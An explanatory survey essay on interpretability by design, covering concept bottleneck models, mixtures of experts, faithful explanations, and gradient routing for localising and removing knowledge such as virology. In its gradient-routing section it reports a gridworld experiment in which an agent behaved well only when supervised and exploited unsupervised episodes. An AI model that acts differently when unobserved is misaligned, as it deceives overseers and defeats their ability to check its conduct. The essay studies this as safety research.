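# Human-supplied structure in neural networks: does it make models readable, and what happens when it is wrong?

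## Structure that people supply to a model, and what a faithful explanation is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts on example data. Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers how the network reaches an answer. Interpretability research tries to find out, mostly by examining networks after training. In a smaller branch of this research, people choose part of the network's organisation beforehand, in terms they already understand, and train the network with that structure in place.

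*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, a bird classifier built using 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary classifier predicts the species directly from pixels, but this one first predicts the 112 attributes and then computes the species from those predictions alone. Its output is f(g(x)), where g turns the photograph x into attribute scores and f turns the scores into a species. For one bird in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), such scores include 0.75 for grey wings, 0.99 for a solid breast pattern and less than 0.01 for a dagger-shaped bill. A birder can read and correct these scores. If the wing is plainly brown, she can lower the score for grey wings, and f recomputes the species.

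The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters. A training loss is a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the labels; the bird classifier has one loss for the attributes and another for the species. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The network also computes intermediate lists of numbers between the pixels and the answer, called hidden representations. In an ordinary network, a single entry in such a list often responds to several unrelated things, whereas the bird classifier has one list of 112 entries that each have a name.

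A concept is a property that people have a name for and train a model to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no word for. A list of concepts written in advance can include only those with names.

### Modules, routers and experts

A module is a part of a network that is meant to do one identifiable job. The term conflates how the part is connected with what it does. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports networks whose sub-networks had fairly separate wiring but almost no division of labour. Each sub-network reliably did its own job only when the connections between them were very sparse.

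Conversely, a network can have working modules that nobody built and that no list of neurons would pick out. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests for modules in small networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. It uses a test from neuroscience, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms task A and spares task B, and damage to another part does the opposite. In one type of network, knocking out chosen sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Knocking out chosen directions in the hidden representation, each spread over many neurons, gave 0.47.

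Many large language models contain more visible modules, called experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes this design, a mixture of experts, in which many parallel sub-networks replace one large one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores all the experts, converts the scores into probabilities and selects the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), the sum over the selected experts of each one's output Eᵢ(x) times its probability gᵢ(x). Such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on a given token, so they need little computation for their size. Designers usually add a loss term that spreads the tokens evenly across experts, because otherwise a few experts receive nearly all of them.

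Nobody assigns an expert its subject, and the subjects that form are odd. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, and grouped those features by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject would have one group. They found an average of 11.3 groups per expert, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. So experts save computation, but they correspond only weakly to fields of knowledge.

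### What people can fix in advance

A structural prior is an assumption about how a task divides into parts. People build it into a model's architecture or training before the model sees the data. It is one form of inductive bias, which Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which basically implies that an algorithm with no preference among functions cannot generalise. Standard image networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position, on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a beak looks the same wherever it appears. That assumption speeds up learning but doesn't make anything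 readable. The structural priors discussed here also divide the task into parts that people have words for.

People can decide three things before training: which variables exist, what may depend on what, and which data may change which parameters. In the bird classifier, the variables are the 112 attributes, and the species prediction may depend on the photograph only through them. The third choice is separate from the other two. For example, gradient routing, a training method in which people choose which parameters each kind of data may update, could confine whatever the network learns from photographs of gulls to one block of parameters. Koh and colleagues faced a similar choice with the bird classifier, because the species labels could change the attribute detector if they trained g and f jointly but not if they trained them independently.

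Specifying one of these does not determine the others. Koh and colleagues describe a multi-task model that predicts attributes and species in parallel from the same photograph. It has the same variables as their classifier and may predict the attributes accurately. But editing its attribute scores does not change the species prediction, because no path leads from the scores to that prediction.

Wiring also includes the form of a dependence. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of medical risk scoring, where users may need a score that moves in only one direction as a risk factor grows. The paper points out that a designer can guarantee this by restricting the model from the start to functions that behave this way.

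Any of these choices can be a strict constraint or a preference that training may override. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference with the image networks just described. The strict version deletes most of the connections in a general network and forces others to share the same values. The soft version keeps every connection and adds a penalty to the loss for departing from the pattern. In earlier experiments that Wilson reviews, the soft version often did as well as the strict one where the data fitted the assumption exactly, and significantly better where they fitted it only roughly. This is a good argument for soft constraints when the goal is accuracy, but they are less useful to someone who wants to read the model, because they don't guarantee that the trained model follows the pattern.

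### Interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretation

Interpretability by design means building a model so that people can read its own computation. Post-hoc interpretation uses separate tools to examine a finished model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the first approach and distinguishes it from the second by requiring that the interpretable parts lie on the "critical computation path", so that modifying them directly alters the output. The bird classifier meets this requirement, but the multi-task model does not, however good its attribute scores are. A probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher trains afterwards to detect wing colour in an ordinary network's hidden representation, also fails the test.

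Several groups have added a side channel to recover accuracy, which lets information reach the output without passing through the named concepts. These hybrids are hard to classify by this test. Gao and colleagues still count them as interpretable by design, but accept that their explanations match the computation less closely. The test also depends mostly on what counts as "interpretable", because every working neuron in an ordinary network lies on the path that computes the output. Being on that path doesn't show that a part means what its label says.

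The survey sorts designs by five principles, which differ a good deal in how much people supply:

- Functional transparency gives the computation a simple mathematical form. In a generalised additive model the output is a sum of separate functions, F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), and one can plot each function on its own.
- Concept alignment ties internal variables to human concepts, as in the bird classifier.
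- Representational decomposability keeps different factors, such as the several senses of a word, in separate parts of the representation.
- Explicit modularisation divides the work among modules and routes each input to some of them.
- Latent sparsity induction only pushes the network to use few connections or few active units, and leaves it to training to decide what they do.

Barez and colleagues reserve "interpretable by design" for structural constraints such as sparsity. They put concept bottlenecks in a separate class because people also dictate the meanings in those models. The wider usage of Gao and colleagues is more convenient for comparing the two, but the distinction matters because a sparse network, unlike a fixed list of attributes, can reveal a feature that nobody thought of.

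### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge bases a legal decision on reasoning the model did not use.

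They also imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because highlighted content words look more convincing, which helps them tell when the model is right. Yet the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked, so users' success cannot measure faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot measure it either, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

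Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs verifying, even for models designed to be interpretable. Their example is attention weights, the numbers by which a language model combines information from different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view. The reasoning that current language models write out before answering poses the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that extra training to make this text faithful has had only partial success, and proposes by-design models as one way around the problem.

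The usual check is to change something inside the model and see how the output changes. Observation alone is not enough, because a hidden representation may contain information that later layers never use. For example, a probe might recover wing colour perfectly from a network whose species predictions ignore it. Even a score that lies on the path to the output can be high and have no effect. The table that gives 0.75 for grey wings also lists their contribution as zero. Barez and colleagues describe the standard procedure, activation patching. Researchers run the model on an input x and record some measure M of the result, such as its confidence in the right species. They then run it again with the values in a part S replaced by reference values, for example from another photograph. The effect of S is the first measurement minus the second. A part is necessary for a behaviour if replacing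 it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. The parts that researchers pick out in ordinary networks are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and according to the same survey they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

Interventions can mislead too. If someone sets every wing-colour score to zero, f receives a combination unlike any in its training, so its response is poor evidence of how it normally operates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful, relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance, if its relevance scores predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered states they produce. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*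 (2026) adds that faithfulness also depends on the range of data in question and may be approximate. Both accounts fit Jacovi and Goldberg's call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

### Two ways for a structural prior to fail

The model may not follow the structure. Or it may follow it, and the structure is wrong.

A network can break a rule even when its architecture seems to enforce it. Image networks that apply the same detector at every position should respond to a shifted picture with an equally shifted representation. Small sampling errors break this rule, and Wilson cites the finding that vision transformers, which don't have the rule built in, can follow it more closely after training. A concept model would have a similar problem if its grey-wing score also carried information about the background, for example,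 or if its species prediction used the photograph without going through the concept scores.

The bird data provide an example of the other failure. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. A classifier that learned this perfectly would report black wings for a crow with white ones. The report would be wrong about the bird, but it would match the model's computation and so pass any test of faithfulness.

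Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that checks of accuracy and faithfulness cannot detect a mistake about the structure of the world, because neither takes that structure as an input. Accuracy checks compare predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare an explanation with a model. Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations faithfully showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right on the film, and swapping the markers between images confirmed this. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Recognizing that the markers were a spurious feature required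 knowledge of hospitals and radiology.

Oh and Jin argue that building in the right structure does not solve the problem, because the structure is itself a claim about the world that people make when they choose the architecture. They grant that a model forced to work through the right parts cannot rely on the patient's position on the table instead of signs of disease. But this holds only if the part labelled "disease" detects disease, and the constraint does not determine how the model computes each part. A mistaken structure can also reduce accuracy directly, since, as Battaglia and colleagues warn, it may constrain the model too strongly to fit the data well.

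Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to build. Some would fix the variables and the connections between them, and make the model predict through named concepts, so that people can read and correct each step. Others would leave the representation mostly free but fix where each kind of knowledge is learned, so that people can find it and switch it off. A third group distrusts lists and assignments drawn up in advance. They would impose only weaker constraints such as sparsity, let the parts form in training, and name them afterwards. Barez and colleagues lean this way for safety work, where the most important failures may be ones nobody has listed. Experiments can address much of this dispute. They can test whether information beyond the named concepts passes through or around the concept layer, whether each named part does what its name suggests, and how much damage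 a mistaken structure does. It also matters whether any of these designs is practical in a large language model, and whether the intended users make better decisions when they can see and correct the concepts.

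## The case for making a model predict through named concepts

An explanation produced after a model is trained can be wrong, and the reader usually has no way to find out. People who want models to predict through named concepts would therefore rather make the explanation part of the computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the classic statement of this view.

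Many post-hoc explanation methods fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so any useful imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, would accept less faithful explanations than Rudin would.

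Even a model that imitates another's answers perfectly may reach them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model relied on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race as a stand-in for them. COMPAS itself may depend on race only through these correlations. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

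Other methods highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Rudin shows two highlighted versions of the same photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them.

Some of these methods give sensible-looking results even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard tools produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. These tools include probes and even some methods that intervene on the network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions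 because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is, but they don't conclude that people should build different models.

A complete account of a finished network would avoid these problems, but nobody has produced one for a large model. One difficulty, according to Barez and colleagues, is that researchers can find a part that contributes to a behaviour without knowing how many other parts also do. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pursued a full account for years. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now favours work that is likely to help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their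 reasoning, and the team increasingly has to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), though both teams still study finished networks.

Some researchers think trained networks are much easier to read than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If this holds generally, there is less need to impose names in advance, though the neurons that form may still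 not match the properties a doctor wants to check.

### Why not just use a simple model?

Rudin proposes restricting a model's form until people can follow it. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. A model with three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because they exposed mistakes in the data that the team could then fix.

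These examples all use tables of data whose columns already mean something, and Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy applies mainly to such data. A photograph has no column for wing colour. A concept bottleneck model is trained to produce such columns, which a much simpler second step then uses to predict the species. Rudin's argument applies fully only to that second step. The network that fills in the columns remains as hard to read as any other, so the design explains how the model got from "grey wings" to the species but not from the pixels to "grey wings".

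### From input to concepts to answer

Earlier researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a general method for turning an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

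They tested the recipe on knee X-rays as well as birds. The input x is an X-ray, and the answer y is a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis. The model computes the answer in two steps:

1. The network g computes ĉ = g(x), a list of ten estimates for properties such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the space in the joint.
2. The smaller network f computes ŷ = f(ĉ), the estimated grade. It receives nothing else.

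Radiologists supplied the true concepts c and the true grade y for each X-ray. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts ĉ are from c, summed over the concepts. The task loss L_Y measures how far the predicted grade ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use these losses.

- **Independent training** teaches the two parts separately. The network g learns to predict concepts from X-rays, and f learns to predict grades from the radiologists' concepts. The two parts first meet when the model is in use, and f then has to work with g's estimates.
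- **Sequential training** teaches g first, in the same way, and then freezes it. The second part, f, learns from g's estimates, so it can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- **Joint training** teaches both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ is a positive number that sets how much the concepts matter. Here the task loss can also change g.

Joint training approaches ordinary training, in which the middle units can mean anything, as λ approaches zero, and it approaches sequential training as λ grows very large. So the designer has to decide how far the model may depart from the named concepts to get better answers.

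### Hard and soft concepts

A concept passed to f can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning a number in between, such as a probability of 0.75. Networks usually compute an unbounded score first, called a logit, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993.

Soft concepts are easier to train because the gradient of the task loss can pass through them to g. A tiny change in g's parameters slightly shifts a probability. If f receives only 0 or 1, the same change almost never alters f's input, so the gradient with respect to g is zero nearly everywhere and joint training can't use it to improve g. Soft concepts also preserve uncertainty. Rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.99 into 1, although f should probably rely more on the second.

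But a number with many possible values can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Researchers call this leakage, and it is the main objection to soft concepts.

Independent training does not need a gradient from f to g, so f can learn from true values of 0 and 1. Models trained this way often still use soft values after training. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for example, f learned from true concepts but then received probabilities.

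Koh and colleagues found that probabilities can be harder to train with than raw logits. Their joint bird model got 19.9% of species wrong when f received logits and 22.4% when it received probabilities. They suspect that the sigmoid's flat ends cause this. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but below 0.01 at a logit of 5, so little of the gradient gets through there. However, people cannot easily correct logits, because there is no true logit for "this bird has grey wings".

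### How accurate the first models were

The table gives Koh and colleagues' results on new images. The knee column shows the root mean square error, which is roughly how far a prediction typically is from the radiologists' grade.

| Model | Knee grade error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

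The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential version matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. All three versions did worse than the ordinary network on the bird task, where the joint version came closest.

I would expect the knee task to suit this design unusually well, because radiologists use these same ten properties to assign the grade.

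The list is therefore close to complete by definition. The 112 yes-or-no bird attributes, however, do not define a species, and they leave out some information an ordinary network can use.

A small mathematical example in the same paper also shows when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. The input has d numbers, there are k concepts, and the two noise variances are σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the answer. With enough training data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

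((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 100 input numbers and concept noise a tenth as large as answer noise, the bound is about 0.18, so a short list of reliably labelled concepts can greatly reduce the data needed. The calculation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, and a designer often doesn't know whether it does.

The models also predicted the concepts well. In bird photographs, they got about 3% of the attributes wrong, or roughly four of the 112 in each. Probes that Koh and colleagues trained on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. This supports training a model to predict specific concepts when people know which ones they need, because an ordinary network may not represent them cleanly.

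Another experiment tested whether concepts protect a model from irrelevant cues. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models, so the concept layer gave only partial protection. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a weaker clue to colour than to species. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes.

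### Correcting a concept while the model is in use

To correct a concept, an expert replaces ĉⱼ with the true value cⱼ and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the true values from the dataset. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much correcting the concepts helps depends on how the model was trained. With no corrections, the independent knee model was slightly worse than the other two. With all ten concepts corrected, it was the best, because its f had been trained on true concept values and now received them. In the other two versions, f had been trained on g's estimates, and the true values were unlike those training inputs.

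Joint training can even make correction harmful. In one knee model with λ = 0.01, the values of the concept units drifted so far from the concepts they were named for that inserting the true values slightly increased the error. On the bird task, the joint model that used logits was the most accurate of the three before correction, but correcting its concepts did not improve it. To correct a concept, the researchers had to replace its logit with the 5th or 95th percentile from the training data, a crude substitute for "absent" or "present". Correction worked when they passed probabilities to f instead, but that model had the higher error rate already mentioned.

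For birds, the simulated expert corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. The gain became large only after several such answers, partly because the questions came in random order. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the dataset gives every bird of a species the same attributes, so each correct answer narrows down the species more than it would in the field. The knee experiment has a related weakness, since the "true" concepts mostly came from a single radiologist. Only studies with real users can show whether people would gain as much.

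### Richer concepts and automatic lists

The original design requires a complete list of concepts, human labels for all of them, and a single number to represent each one. Later work relaxes each requirement.

Concept embedding models, which Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the single number with a vector (a list of numbers). For each concept, the network computes one vector, c⁺, to represent the concept being present and another, c⁻, to represent it being absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. An expert corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Unlike a single score, the vectors can describe what kind of grey wing the bird has. Barez and colleagues note the drawback that the design recovers accuracy by letting through information that people cannot interpret.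 A correction changes which vector f receives, but both vectors still depend on the photograph.

The original concept bottleneck models estimate each concept separately, although a bird with grey wings is more likely to have a grey back. Gao and colleagues describe another extension, stochastic concept bottleneck models, which learn how concepts vary together. When an expert corrects one concept, the estimates of related concepts can also improve, so the expert has fewer to check.

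Human labels are the most expensive part of building these models. *Label-free* models avoid them by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can score how well a picture matches a phrase. Language models can do the same job for text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models as using GPT-4 to infer the concepts in each text, and applies a similar idea to hate speech. It uses simple adjectives as concepts, on the grounds that language models can score them well and people can easily check them.

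Automatic lists can run to thousands of concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, argue that this defeats the purpose, since nobody can inspect that many. Their method starts from a large pool of unnamed features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has found in an existing model. It also trains an ordinary classifier as a teacher. Each round, it looks for inputs on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output badly and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. On six image and two text datasets, the resulting models stayed close to the teacher's accuracy while using about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods.

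The names come last in this method. An automatic system proposes them, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check them, which is feasible for a few dozen names. Unlike in the original proposal, nobody decides in advance which properties the model should use, so the method can find useful ones that experts would have missed. But an expert can no longer be sure that the properties they care about will be there to correct.

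### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) gives a practical reason for bringing the design to language models. Researchers had used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in a trained model respond to, but this took so much computation that they could cover only a small fraction of the neurons. If each neuron in one layer has its meaning from the start, researchers don't have to work it out afterwards.

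Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, developed this into a design called CB-LLM. In outline, the text-classification version begins with ChatGPT writing a list of concepts for the task. A text embedding model then converts the concepts and the training texts into vectors, placing similar meanings close together. The similarity between a text and a concept becomes the text's label for that concept. The language model learns to reproduce these labels in its concept layer, and a final layer predicts the class from that layer's output.

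This costs much less than asking a language model about every text. Sun and colleagues note that Text Bottleneck Models need several GPT-4 queries per text and had therefore used only 250 texts from each dataset. CB-LLM needs no such queries to label its training data or to classify a new text. The labels are only as accurate as the similarity scores, though, and a text that denies being angry may still score as similar to the concept "anger".

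Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts cannot hold everything the next word depends on, such as grammar, names and the argument so far. CB-LLM therefore adds a pathway of unnamed units alongside the concept layer. Gao and colleagues write the result as y = f(c, z), where c is the concepts and z is the unnamed part. CB-LLM uses adversarial training to stop z from duplicating the concepts. A detector learns to recover the concepts from z, while the main model learns to make the detector fail. Steerling-8B, a later language model with eight billion parameters, is also built around named concepts.

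### What proponents say follows

The first benefit is exact attribution. If f is linear, the score for species s is

score_s = b_s + Σⱼ w_sj·ĉⱼ,

where b_s is a constant and w_sj is the weight that connects concept j to that species. If grey wings have a value of 0.75 and a weight of 2, they contribute exactly 1.5 to the score. The contributions and the constant add up to the whole score, so there is no second model whose agreement anyone has to check. This is the closest that a network for images or text comes to what Rudin asked for.

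A linear f makes a model easier to read, but the model may then benefit less from an expert's corrections. The bird models used a linear f, while the main knee models used a small three-layer network, whose output cannot be divided exactly among the concepts. When Koh and colleagues tried a linear f on the knees, accuracy before correction was similar, but correction helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

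Proponents also expect the design to let experts apply their knowledge. A radiologist may recognise that an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image, but be unable to locate the resulting error inside a network of millions of parameters. With a concept layer, she can change the bone spur estimate and see whether the predicted grade changes. She can also ask what the model would have predicted if the joint space had looked normal. The answer describes only the model's behaviour. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can help to predict arthritis without causing it. Lowering the swelling score may lower the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

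The same kind of edit can control a language model's behaviour. A developer could hold the unit for insulting language at a low value while the model writes, without retraining the model or searching for the right neurons. This works only if the model cannot produce insults through the other pathway, so CB-LLM tries to remove concept information from that pathway.

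## The case for assigning knowledge to chosen parts of the network

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) argues that people don't need to understand a whole AI system if they can control a few safety-critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity to deceive. For example, a developer who worries that a language model could help someone make a pathogen may only need to know which parts hold its knowledge of virology and be able to delete them. This aim is more modest than that of researchers who try to understand whole systems, either by taking finished networks apart or by building readable ones such as concept bottleneck models.

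This approach requires less human input than a concept bottleneck. People label some of the training data as virology and choose a block of neurons for it, but they don't have to list the properties behind every answer or decide how the network should represent a virus. Cloud and colleagues call this mechanistic supervision, meaning the use of labelled data to influence a network's internals. The neurons inside the block are as hard to read as any others. But *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that builds on this work, predicts that the block would still help interpretability researchers by giving them a much smaller region to search when they study how the model handles virology.

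One alternative is to leave virology out of the training data, which works well if the labels are good. But good labels are expensive, and hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology material. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so using it discards more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also removes virology for every user of the model, including vaccine laboratories that need it.

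### Masking the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients by working back through the layers from the loss. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass, where it multiplies the gradients by a mask that people choose according to the kind of data. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and a value of 0 blocks it.

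Suppose v is a unit in the network and each u is a unit that takes v's output as input. Ordinary training finds the gradient of the loss L at v by adding up the contributions that come back through every u. Gradient routing gives each connection a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · (∂̃L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v).

The tilde marks a gradient that the weights have altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training.

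In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the method changes one line in the loop that runs the layers. With shortened variable names, the loop is:

```python
for layer, m in zip(layers, masks):
    out = layer(x)
    x = m * out + (1 - m) * out.detach()
```

The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but stops gradients from flowing back through them. The two terms add up to `out`, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. Only the first term carries a gradient, and m scales that gradient. For example, m could be 1 for the first 80 neurons and 0 for the others whenever the text is about virology. All the neurons would still help to predict that text, but of the weights that feed this layer, only those going into the first 80 neurons would learn from it.

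### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, in this case 32, and then reconstructs the image from the list. The masks let digits 0–4 train only the first half of the list and digits 5–9 only the second half, and they penalised large values to encourage the halves to specialise. To test the split, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This test is fairly demanding, because the new decoder could have used any information about 0–4 that remained in the second half.

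They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters, in which each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers. Whenever the next word was "California", the masks blocked the gradient in layers 6–18 for every entry in this list except the first. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which nobody had assigned to it. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

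Cloud and colleagues remove a topic from a model with a method they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to some layers, direct the topic's training updates mainly to those neurons, and delete them after training. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted topic was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of the topic than training a new model without the labelled ones. But the model got worse at the other stories, roughly in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, the model trained without them was the hardest one to reteach the topic to.

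A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, had more mixed results. The researchers routed only 20 virology-related words, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short period of further training on web text repaired most of the general damage, and the researchers then tried to reteach the topic with two of the papers. Afterwards, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above on biology papers. Nearly all of that difference remained when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words, though the lasting effect was small.

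Cloud and colleagues' last experiment applied the idea to behaviour. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In only some episodes does the trainer learn which one the agent reached, and the agent can see in advance whether the trainer will know. An agent trained with ordinary rewards exploited this. It avoided the ghost when supervised, but when unsupervised it went to the ghost if it was nearby.

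The routed agent had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. In supervised episodes, only one of the two experts learned, the one for the square the agent had reached, and the gate learned to select it. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to favour the diamond expert. This agent did better than the feasible alternatives even when the trainer could identify only 1% of the squares. At 5%, it did as well as the alternatives did with six times as much supervision. However, the network was tiny, and the method assumes that the agent still behaves sensibly after part of it is switched off.

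### Absorption and entanglement

In all the experiments after the first, the chosen region also learned from data that people had not routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose an explanation. Training on labelled virology text builds useful features in the virology block. When the model meets unlabelled virology text, those features already help to predict it, so the error is smaller and the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. Unlabelled examples may also strengthen the block further.

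The block can absorb knowledge from unlabelled text only if it is active while the model processes that text. In the forest experiment, Cloud and colleagues also tried a design with two separate experts in each layer, one for forest stories and one for everything else. Unlabelled forest stories went to the second expert, so that expert also learned about forests. Deleting the forest expert removed the topic only if every forest story had a label. *Selective modularity* warns that gates can cause the same problem if they switch a block off when it should be absorbing knowledge.

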